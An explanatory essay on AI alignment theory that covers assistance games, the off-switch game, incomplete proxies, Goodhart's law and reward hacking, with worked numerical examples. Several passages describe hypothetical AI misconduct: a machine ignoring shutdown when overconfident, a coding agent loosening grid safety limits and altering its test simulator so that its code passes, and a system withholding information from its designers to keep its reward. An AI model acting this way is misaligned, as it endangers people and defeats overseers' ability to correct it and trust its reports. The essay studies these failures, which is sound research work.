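Neither study tests the orthogonality thesis directly. A direct test would require raising a system's intelligence, keeping everything else about its training the same, and seeing whether its goals improved. Betley and colleagues instead changed the training, and most of their model's answers remained acceptable. A disturbing answer also doesn't prove that the model has a lasting goal, since it may have been playing a villain only in that reply.

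### Knowing what people want and wanting it

The model with the trigger phrase had the same stored knowledge whether or not the phrase appeared. That knowledge included enough about human wishes to produce a decent answer, but the model sometimes gave a malicious one. Knowing what people want is a capability, and we can expect it to improve as systems become more intelligent. It can help a nurse care for a patient or a swindler choose a lie his victim will believe.

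Greater intelligence can remove one cause of bad outcomes, misunderstanding what people want. A machine that understood King Midas would know that he didn't want his dinner turned to gold. But to act on that knowledge, it would also need the goal of giving him what he wanted. Russell's alternative to the standard model is meant to provide both the understanding and the goal, because the machine's goal is to satisfy preferences that it has to learn.

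*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) sets out the mathematics of the assistance game. The robot has to learn the reward by watching the human, and because she knows it is learning from her, she has a reason to teach it.

Russell gives an example in *Human Compatible* (2019). Harriet values a paperclip at some amount between $0 and $1, and a staple at $1 minus that amount. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Her robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

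Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 52 cents and a staple at 48. If she were alone, she would make two paperclips, worth $1.04, rather than one of each, worth $1. But the robot would take two paperclips as a sign that she strongly prefers them and would make 90 more, for a total of 92 worth $47.84. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is worth $51. She therefore makes one of each to show that she is nearly indifferent. She would switch to paperclips only if she valued them at more than about 55 cents.

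### The off-switch calculation

Uncertainty about its objective can also give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. A machine that is sure of its objective, and that its plan is the best way to achieve it, expects to do worse if somebody stops it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies a machine that is uncertain about its objective.

Suppose an assistant could book a nonrefundable holiday for its user. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she would love the trip, which is worth +10 to her, and a 0.4 chance that she would hate it, which is worth −20. It can book the trip, switch itself off, or propose the trip and let her decide. If she knows what she wants, she will allow a good trip and switch the assistant off to stop a bad one. The expected payoffs are:

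- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If the user knows what she wants, the assistant can never expect to do worse by deferring to her, whatever the payoffs and probabilities. This is another application of Good's theorem, with the user's decision as the free information.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the user makes the wrong decision with chance e, whether the trip is good or bad. She then allows a good trip with chance 1 − e and a bad one with chance e, so deferring yields

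0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e.

If she errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 4.6. If she errs more than 3/7 of the time (about 43%), the assistant does better to switch itself off without asking. Few people err that often when choosing holidays, but they might when judging a machine's plan for a power grid if they don't understand the plan. The case for deferring may therefore weaken as machines become more capable than the people who supervise them.

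The calculation assumes the machine already has the right final goal, so it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis. The 10 and the −20 are the user's payoffs, and the machine treats them as its own. A machine whose only goal was to earn commissions from hotels could be just as uncertain about her tastes, but if it expected to be paid either way, it would have no reason to ask.

### A wrong prior and a certain machine

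A machine's prior is what it believes before it sees any evidence. If the prior is badly wrong, the machine may be confident when it should ask. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) showed that a machine with a mistaken model of human preferences can have a reason to ignore a shutdown command. The table shows how this can happen in the holiday example. The trip's true chance of being good stays at 60% and the user's error rate stays at 10%, while the assistant's belief changes.

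| Assistant's belief that the trip is good | Payoff it expects from acting | Payoff it expects from deferring | What it does | True expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2.00 | **4.60** | Defers | 4.6 |
| 80% | 4.00 | **6.80** | Defers | 4.6 |
| 95% | **8.50** | 8.45 | Acts | −2 |
| 99% | **9.70** | 8.89 | Acts | −2 |

Moderate overconfidence does no harm here. But when the assistant's confidence reaches around 95%, it starts to follow its own judgment over the user's, and her expected payoff drops from 4.6 to −2.

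Learning can also give a machine less reason to defer to people, because it becomes more certain of what they want as it watches them. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. This is harmless if the machine has learned the right preferences. But people's actions are an imperfect guide to what they want, and a machine with a wrong theory of how people make mistakes can become certain of the wrong preferences. It would then resist correction when people most needed to correct it.

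Russell answers that designers should give the machine a broad prior that doesn't rule out any preferences people might have, and make it allow for preferences that change, so that it always has something left to learn. This helps, but nobody knows how to write a prior that is sure to include what people want. A machine also can't learn about something its model leaves out, however long it observes people.

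Smitha Milli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* that when people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences correctly can do better than one that always obeys. This advantage can disappear if the robot's model of what people care about is wrong. They suggest that robots should decide when to obey, but lean toward obedience.

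In the holiday example, suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the trip is good, but its designer requires it to ask anyway. If its confidence is justified, asking lowers the expected value by 0.81, from 9.70 to 8.89. If the true chance that the trip is good is only 60%, asking raises the expected value by 6.6. The designer should therefore require asking if she thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the assistant is overconfident in this way.

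## What happens when the objective leaves out something people care about?

Engineers can write only part of what people value into an objective. The designers of a social media feed can count clicks, but they have no good way to measure how well the people in a town get along. Leaving something out is harmless if the system has no reason to change it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to work out when a system has such a reason and how much people can lose.

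### Four attributes and one budget

In the model, L numbers, called attributes, describe the state of the world. Each stands for something people value, and people's utility rises whenever any attribute rises. A robot, meaning any AI system, maximizes a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. Midas's wish was a proxy of this kind, since it covered gold but not food.

The robot works under two limits. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The attributes also draw on shared resources, so once those are fully used, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

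Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. Because user attention and screen space are limited, A² + B² + C² + D² can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use A + B as the proxy.

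Suppose the system starts with a chronological feed, which has plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue. The table shows one path it could take from there. The path is calculated from the paper's formulas, with a minimum of zero for every attribute, but does not appear in the paper itself.

| A, B, C, D | Proxy (A + B) | True utility (A + B + C + D) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
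| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | **20** |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

Both scores rise at first, because revenue and engagement start low, when increasing them uses little of the budget. Raising A from 1 to 1.1 uses only 0.21 of the budget of 100, while raising it from 7 to 7.1 uses 1.41. After the even split, each step lowers diversity and well-being by more than it raises the proxy. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 but lowers the score for everything people care about by 1.86. A company that watched only the proxy would count every step as an improvement.

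A proxy that includes more of the attributes does less damage here. If the proxy is a plain sum, maximizing any one attribute gives people a utility of 10, any two 14.1, any three 17.3 and all four 20. The original feed gave them 16, so a proxy that omitted only one of the four attributes would still improve on it.

### Why the omitted attributes fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the proxy rises with every attribute it includes, and the robot settles in a final state, then every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the robot could raise the proxy by reducing diversity slightly and using the freed resources to increase revenue, so it would not have settled.

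The robot doesn't need to have anything against diversity. It only needs a use for the resources that diversity takes up.

The theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad, because the floors may be high. If a law kept diversity and well-being from falling below 4, the recommender would end at (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4), with a true utility of 19.7. In this example, any floor above 1 makes full optimization better than the original feed. An incomplete proxy can therefore be useful if somebody can measure what it leaves out and enforce a minimum standard.

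### When the loss has no limit

For any level of utility, however low, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which fully optimizing any incomplete proxy takes people below that level, as long as at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility is compact. Loosely, if we push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than the chosen level. So the robot can't keep trading one attribute for another forever while people stay reasonably well off.

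For example, suppose a company splits 10 units of resources between revenue, which the proxy includes, and safety, which it doesn't. Safety can go below zero, meaning the company saves money by actively harming people. Each unit of revenue or safety above zero adds 1 to the value people get, and each unit below zero subtracts 3.

| Floor for safety | Revenue after full optimization | True utility |
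|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| −5 | 15 | 0 |
| −20 | 30 | −30 |
| −100 | 110 | −190 |

Each unit of harm adds one unit of revenue, which raises people's utility by 1, but the harm itself lowers it by 3, so they lose 2 overall. The loss is finite for any given floor, but it grows as the floor is lowered. If a unit of harm lowered utility by only 1, utility would stay at 10 however low the floor was. The compactness condition would then fail, and the incomplete proxy would do no damage.

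The condition is likely to hold when each additional unit of something is worth less to people than the last, or takes more resources to produce. Both are common. The floors are harder to generalize about. A feed can't become less diverse than one that shows everybody the same post, so the loss of diversity has a limit. Other things people value, such as physical safety, can fall much further.

### What the model takes for granted

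In the model, every attribute competes for resources, but some real attributes don't. A delivery planner that minimizes fuel use also reduces exhaust fumes, even if its objective leaves out fumes. If an attribute uses no resources, the robot gains nothing by lowering it.

The model also keeps total resources fixed, although a more capable system might find ways to do more with them. If the recommender could raise its budget from 100 to 128, it would end at (8, 8, 0, 0), and people would be back at a utility of 16. Any further growth would leave them better off than with the original feed, despite the bad proxy. People who expect AI to bring broad benefit could fairly object that the model omits this growth. But growth helps less when floors are low. In the safety example with a floor of −100, resources would have to grow from 10 to 210 to bring utility back to 10.

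Finally, the theorems assume that the robot maximizes one unchanging proxy to the end. If the recommender had stopped at (5, 5, 5, 5), it would have been a great success. But the proxy is still rising at that point, so the recommender can't tell from the proxy that it should stop.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that attributes compete. It considers a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, and a system capable enough to find the highest-scoring policy. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so the code still passes. These changes make a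 catastrophic blackout more likely.

Designers could fix that objective once they noticed the problem, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. Their main theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about people's wishes a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the single most attainable outcome if it tried. D gets larger as safe outcomes become rarer. Any given safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the objective has to identify a long list of safe outcomes, with roughly 1/p entries.

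The amount of information the objective needs depends on the model's assumptions. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, a given outcome is attainable one time in a million, and the designers want a safe result 99% of the time. In the simplest version of the model, the objective then needs at least 6.5 million bits, or about 0.8 megabytes, which is less than many phone photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive, because describing one outcome in full might take terabytes and the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. But if many outcomes are safe, identifying one takes far less information than describing it in full.

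The theorem also assumes that you can't infer anything about how good one outcome is from how good another is. Human values don't fit this assumption, since anyone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad can guess that a blackout in the next city is bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of equally good outcomes, and argue that the requirement stays large if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They still assume that you can't infer anything about how good one group is from how good another is.

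They also prove that a limited amount of optimization can help. Under a mild condition, some combination of proxy and optimization pressure (how hard the system searches for a high score) does better than the harmless starting policy, however little information designers can supply. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It shows that a suitable level of pressure exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

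### Changing the proxy along the way

Designers usually revise an objective eventually, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to use this. One is to keep the robot from changing the attributes its proxy leaves out. If those stay fixed, and the proxy values the other attributes as people do, any gain in the proxy is a gain for people. But it is hard to build a robot that leaves alone a large number of things nobody has listed. The restriction can also prevent any progress. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units, so a recommender that had to preserve both couldn't raise A + B at all.

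The other way is to update the proxy at regular intervals. At each check, people choose the J attributes that currently give them the most utility per unit of resources. At (1, 1, 7, 7), those are revenue and engagement, so A + B is a good proxy. At (7, 7, 1, 1), they are diversity and well-being, so the designers should switch to C + D. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four are equal, and the designers should switch the robot off.

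Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating in this way improves people's utility under these conditions:

- The robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to raise one in the proxy. If it could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.
- The robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people check. A recommender that went from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (7, 7, 1, 1) between two checks would have gained people nothing.
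- People can still change the proxy or switch the robot off, and the robot doesn't get in their way.

The condition on speed makes this harder as systems become more capable, because a faster system needs more frequent checks. Wiener also worried about machines that act before people can step in.

Combining the two methods can work even better. Suppose the designers first have the recommender maximize A + C while keeping B and D fixed. It moves to (5, 1, 5, 7), and true utility rises from 16 to 18. If they then have it maximize B + D while keeping A and C fixed, it reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. In the paper's model, repeating such steps leads to the best state whenever utility and the resource constraint have suitable shapes.

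These results require people to know how much of each attribute they have and how much they value it. The model limits how many attributes a proxy can include, but not which ones. In the recommender example, the designers left out well-being because it was hard to measure, and they can't switch to a proxy that includes it until somebody finds a way to measure it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a proxy on people's choices between answers, then trains a language model to score highly on that proxy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tests the effect of updating the proxy by repeating this cycle several times in a simulation, where another model supplies the true reward. Optimizing the proxy did less damage as the proxies improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds, and the problem never disappeared. Restarting from the original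 language model in each round was the most reliable method, although it left less room for optimization. The experiment supports updating as a partial remedy, but it concerns errors in a learned proxy more than attributes that designers left out altogether.

### Paying people for what is easy to measure

Employers have the same problem with workers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that so many employers pay a fixed wage, even when they could pay for results, because most jobs involve several tasks and paying heavily for the measurable ones draws attention away from the rest.

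They take teachers as an example. Schools can measure basic skills with standardized tests, but not curiosity or creative thinking. If each unit of effort on basic skills is worth v₁ to the school, and each unit on creative thinking is worth v₂, the best bonus per unit of effort on basic skills is

v₁ − v₂ × d,

where d is the amount of effort on creative thinking that each extra unit on basic skills displaces. This version ignores the cost of making a teacher's income uncertain. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are both 10. If d is 0.6, the best bonus is 4 instead of 10. If d is 1.2, it is −2, so the school would do better to discourage test preparation. But if work on basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, d is negative. With d at −0.5, the best bonus is 15, more than basic skills are worth on their own.

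Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, the multitask result therefore depends on whether the tasks compete. It has some support from real workplaces. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her students answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own rating. They also cite studies finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory, which predicts weaker sales incentives for employees, but other explanations are possible.

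A building contractor can divide her attention between finishing on time and working carefully, but her client can measure only whether she finishes on time. In the extreme case where a careless job is worth nothing to him, the best bonus for speed is zero, because any bonus would lead her to put all her attention into speed. With a fixed wage, she has no financial reason to favor either task and is willing to divide her time as he asks.

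The fixed wage works because people do some work without being paid extra for it. A machine that only maximizes its reward would have no reason to do anything useful if its reward were the same whatever it did.

When a machine has more than one goal, it may help to weaken the reward for the goal that is easier to reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car. Engineers can easily reward the car for arriving quickly, but they can't reliably reward it for cooperating with other drivers. They may have to reward speed less than they otherwise would so that the weak signal for cooperation has some effect.

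Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest changing the job. An employer can forbid activities that compete with the important work, or give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

### Neglect and damage

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI. A system divides a fixed amount of effort among many qualities of its work, and its evaluators check only some of them. The system behaves as if it followed a weighted average of the evaluators' score, with weight λ, and the designer's objective, with weight 1 − λ. Wang and Huang prove that the system's division of effort is always worse than the best possible one, and that it never puts too much effort into the qualities nobody checks.

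Suppose a report should be readable and accurate, but evaluators check only readability. Both qualities count equally toward the report's value, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. If the objective gives accuracy half the weight of readability (λ = 0.5), the system spends 20% of its effort on accuracy, and the report is worth about 95% of what an even split would produce. If accuracy gets a tenth of the weight (λ = 0.9), the system spends about 1% of its effort on it, and the report is worth about 77% of what an even split would produce.

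Doubling the system's total effort raises both qualities by 41%, whatever λ is. Here a more capable system gives people more of what they want even though its objective is incomplete. Unlike in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, effort can't fall below zero, so the system neglects accuracy but can't gain anything by destroying accuracy that already exists. With the loosened limits on the electricity grid, the agent can gain by destroying something its objective ignores, because it can use up the safety margin to reduce outages. Greater capability is more dangerous when a system can use up things its objective ignores to get more of what the objective rewards.

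Reward hacking means scoring highly on a proxy in a way that fails the designer's objective. Wang and Huang call it a "structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", but their proof supports this only in the sense that some shortfall always remains. The shortfall becomes small as λ approaches zero, so training that brings a system closer to its designer's objective still helps.

They also argue that the problem gets worse as systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every tool and every pair needs one check, 10 tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. Evaluators who can do five checks per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. But a single test of the finished work may catch problems with many pairs at once, so coverage might not fall this fast.

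### What people have besides the contract

A contract between people also leaves things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine one that promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday. It has no terms for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for rotten peas. The parties may not have thought of these cases, or may have decided that writing them down would cost too much. Other terms would be useless because no court could check whether anyone had kept them. Engineers leave gaps in reward functions for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider incomplete rewards routine and largely unavoidable.

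People manage with incomplete contracts because much of what guides their behavior isn't in the contract. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase anyway. If she broke it, a court might make her pay for the damage, her employer might fire her, other people might refuse to hire her, and she would probably feel guilty. None of this affects a robot whose reward counts only boxes, so it knocks the vase over if that is the quickest route.

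Adding a penalty for broken vases would fix this case but not the general problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, most people would want the robot to ignore the vase, though perhaps not if the patients consider it sacred. Courts and social norms let people settle such questions as they come up, without having to foresee them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building AI that can predict what a community would consider wrong and count that against an action. Language models have made the prediction much easier since 2018, but a system will walk around the vase only if its objective also penalizes actions people would disapprove of.

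Another option is to reward the system for more of the consequences of its work. In economics, the equivalent is selling the firm to the agent, who then bears all its profits and losses. An algorithm that labels photographs for a social network could earn rewards for the network's growth and lose them for bad publicity, so an offensive label would lower its reward. This brings the algorithm's objective closer to the company's, but harm to outsiders still counts only if it affects the company.

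People can also renegotiate a contract that turns out badly, although the worker may demand payment for agreeing to the change. Developers don't normally have to bargain with software, since they can rewrite its reward whenever they like. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system able to anticipate the rewrite might withhold information from its designers to keep its original reward. Without that information, the designers might never learn what they had left out.

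## When does optimizing a proxy harder make the real result worse?

A proxy can include everything people care about and still measure it badly. When a system searches for the highest score, it finds good options, but also options that are scored too high. Whether a harder search improves the real result depends on how large the scoring errors can be and which options they favor.

### Goodhart's law

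Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Under either wording, the measure could become merely useless or could do harm.

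David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes:

- **Regressional:** The proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a team that drafts basketball players on height alone will miss better players who are shorter.
- **Extremal:** The correlation holds in the usual range but not far outside it. Someone 2.5 meters tall may have an illness that makes basketball difficult.
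- **Causal:** The proxy and the goal go together only because something else causes both. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and padding an answer then raises its score but not its quality.
- **Adversarial:** Somebody manipulates the proxy on purpose, like a student who cheats in an exam.

The answer-length example comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which warns that its measured trends may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

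### A noisy score that doesn't backfire

Suppose a company uses a test to choose among job applicants. Each applicant has a true value V, and the test adds an error X, so the score is U = V + X. Both V and X follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error has nothing to do with the applicant's true value. Then

E[V | U = u] = u/2.

An applicant who scores 2 has an expected true value of 1, and one who scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The company will be disappointed if it takes the scores at face value. This effect is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. But a higher score still means a better applicant on average, so the company gains by testing more people. The top scorer's expected true value is about 1.1 among 10 applicants and about 2.7 among 10,000.

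A noisier test makes the gain smaller but doesn't reverse it. If the error had three times the standard deviation, the expected true value would be a tenth of the score instead of half.

### One faulty score in a thousand

Now suppose the test is exact for 999 applicants in 1,000, but a software fault adds bonus points to the remaining one's score. The smallest bonus is 100 points, a quarter of the bonuses exceed 200, a sixteenth exceed 400, and so on. The fault affects applicants at random, so those who receive a bonus have an average true value of 0.

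The highest of 10,000 correct scores is about 3.9, so anyone with a bonus beats everyone without one. The expected true value of the top scorer therefore depends on whether the pool contains a faulty score.

| Applicants | Chance of at least one faulty score | True value of the top scorer if no scores were faulty | True value of the top scorer with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
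| 100 | 10% | 2.5 | **2.3** |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 3.9 | 0.0 |

Testing 100 people instead of 10 helps, and the best pool has about 130. Testing 1,000 does more harm than good. With 10,000 applicants, the company might as well choose at random, even though the winning score is higher than in the smaller pools.

For a typical applicant, this test is far more accurate than the noisy one. A company that checked it on a few dozen employees would probably find no errors.

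### Light and heavy tails

The two tests differ in how quickly large errors become rare. An error has a light tail if the chance of exceeding a given size falls at least exponentially as the size grows, as it does for the normal distribution. It has a heavy tail if the chance falls more slowly, as it does for the bonuses, where doubling the size only divides the chance by four (a power law).

Human height has a light tail, so if two strangers have a combined height of 4 meters, both are probably around 2 meters tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two strangers have a combined wealth of $10 billion, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. When a score is the sum of true value and a heavy-tailed error, a very high score probably comes almost entirely from the error.

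*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between score and true value among only the top-scoring options. The paper uses "weak Goodhart" for cases where this correlation falls to zero, so pushing the score higher no longer helps, and "strong Goodhart" for cases where it becomes negative, so pushing the score higher does harm. The table gives the paper's results for errors that are independent of true value.

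| True value | Error | Result of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | True value keeps rising, and the correlation falls toward zero very slowly |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | True value rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
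| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | The correlation becomes negative |

Among the top scorers, score and true value can be negatively correlated even when the error is unrelated to true value. An option of low value needs a larger error to reach the top group, and large power-law errors tend to overshoot by more. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, an option of value g that clears a threshold m has an average score of m + (m − g)/1.5. With a threshold of 10, worthless options (g = 0) that clear it average 16.7 and perfect ones (g = 1) average 16.0. Choosing the highest scorers among them therefore favors the worthless ones.

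El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from such cases. If score and true value have a correlation of 0.99, it may be unwise to select more strictly than the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't hold in every case. In one of their examples where true value also follows a power law, stricter selection becomes harmful only at about the top one in 4 million, though the rule would set the limit at one in 256.

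El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose users gradually come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The score used to choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm underestimated how fast this happens. The score had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, which many engineers would accept. But the version with the best score gave users a satisfaction of 986, while the best available version would have given them 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling because they chose its rules themselves.

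Errors that depend on true value can do even more damage. Suppose the worst fund managers take the biggest risks. An investor who picks the manager with last year's highest return out of thousands will probably get a reckless one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that if the error has its heaviest tail where true value is lowest, stricter selection can lower expected true value without limit, even if the error averages zero at every level of true value.

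### Keeping a model close to where it started

Developers who train language models on human feedback (RLHF) usually penalize the new model for moving far from the original one. They measure the distance by KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

Q(x) is the chance that the original model gives answer x, P(x) is the chance that the new model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. If the original model answers yes half the time and the new one does so 90% of the time, it is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2) = 0.53 bits. In training, developers maximize

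expected proxy reward − β × KL,

where a larger β keeps the new model closer to the original. The hope is that the proxy stays accurate for answers like those people have already judged.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the original model scores above t with probability 1/t². A new model could behave almost exactly like the original but score above t with probability 10/t.

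| Score t of the rare answers | Chance in the original model | Chance in the new model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.12 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 bits |

In both rows, the rare answers contribute at least 10 points to the average score, yet the divergence shrinks toward zero. If those scores are errors, the new model gets a high proxy reward with almost no penalty but is no more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

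With a light tail, the same trick incurs far too large a penalty. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, giving answers that score above 1,000 one time in 100 would produce a divergence of more than 7,000 bits. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error has a light tail and is independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty enough can raise true value to any level.

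They then tested two public reward models, which score answers during RLHF. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for high-scoring texts and found nothing dangerous. Producing the best of these texts 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 19 bits. These results suggest light tails, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and future reward models may differ.

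Developers can also rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward. This is harmless if the extreme scores are mistakes. But a stock-trading program with a capped reward would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Errors that go with mediocre results

The light tails are hard to reconcile with earlier experiments, which found that optimizing a reward model too hard makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the reward model's errors depend on an answer's true value. They also say that OpenAI's reward models, which those experiments used, may have had heavier tails than public ones, or that a better search might have found heavy tails in the public models.

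Kwa and colleagues give an example of how selecting for higher scores can stop improving true value when the error depends on that value. True value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact except for options with a true value between −1 and 1, where it includes a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An exactly scored option reaches 10 only if its true value is at least 10, which has a chance of about 10⁻²³. About one option in 2 million reaches 10 through an error, so almost every option with such a score has a true value between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected true value tends to 0 as the score rises, but on their assumptions it tends to 1. In either case it stops growing, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were independent of true value.

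In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) find, more reassuringly, that if both the goal and the error have light tails, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect. The results may be compatible, since a true value that levels off and one that rises more and more slowly can both count as weak Goodhart. They also give an example, with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error, in which too much optimization does harm.

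### Proxies that can never backfire

Designers might look for a proxy that is safe however hard a system optimizes it. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

Suppose a household robot can cook, clean or stand idle, and gets these rewards:

| Plan | Proxy | True reward |
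|---|---|---|
| Cook every day | 3 | 3 |
| Clean every day | 1 | 2 |
| Stand idle every day | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each morning to cook or stand idle | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy puts cooking, cleaning and idling in the right order. But if the robot switches from cleaning to the coin toss, the proxy rises from 1 to 1.5 and the true reward falls from 2 to 1.5, so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens with almost any proxy if the system can choose among all random policies. The only exceptions are a proxy that gives every policy the same score, which is useless, and one that ranks all policies as the true reward does. This is because expected reward is linear, so a half-and-half mixture of two plans earns the average of their rewards. Two linear scores can agree about every mixture only if one is a rescaled version of the other. Useful unhackable proxies exist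 if the robot has only a limited list of plans, such as the three without a coin toss.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition clearly too restrictive. Its alternative starts from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if fully optimizing it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition formally. If the robot's reference policy is to divide its time equally among the three activities, its true reward is 1.67. Fully optimizing the proxy makes it cook every day, which raises the true reward to 3, so the proxy is not hackable by this definition. The stricter definition is useful to someone who needs a guarantee about every possible change, but most designers only need the finished system to be better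 than what they started with.

### When training hits a wall

A proxy that can backfire doesn't always do so. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures how often backfiring happens in small simulated worlds and gives a geometric explanation for it.

Suppose the household robot has 10 hours a day and spends x of them cooking and y cleaning. The true reward is x + 2y, but the proxy is 2x + y. The robot starts with some idle time, and training changes its schedule in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest.

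| Stage | Cooking | Cleaning | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 3 hours | 5 | 7 |
| No idle time left | 5 hours | 5 hours | 15 | **15** |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10 hours | 0 hours | **20** | 10 |

While the robot has idle time, it can do more of both jobs, so the proxy and the true reward both rise. Once the day is full, it can raise the proxy only by replacing cleaning with cooking. Each hour it swaps adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true reward.

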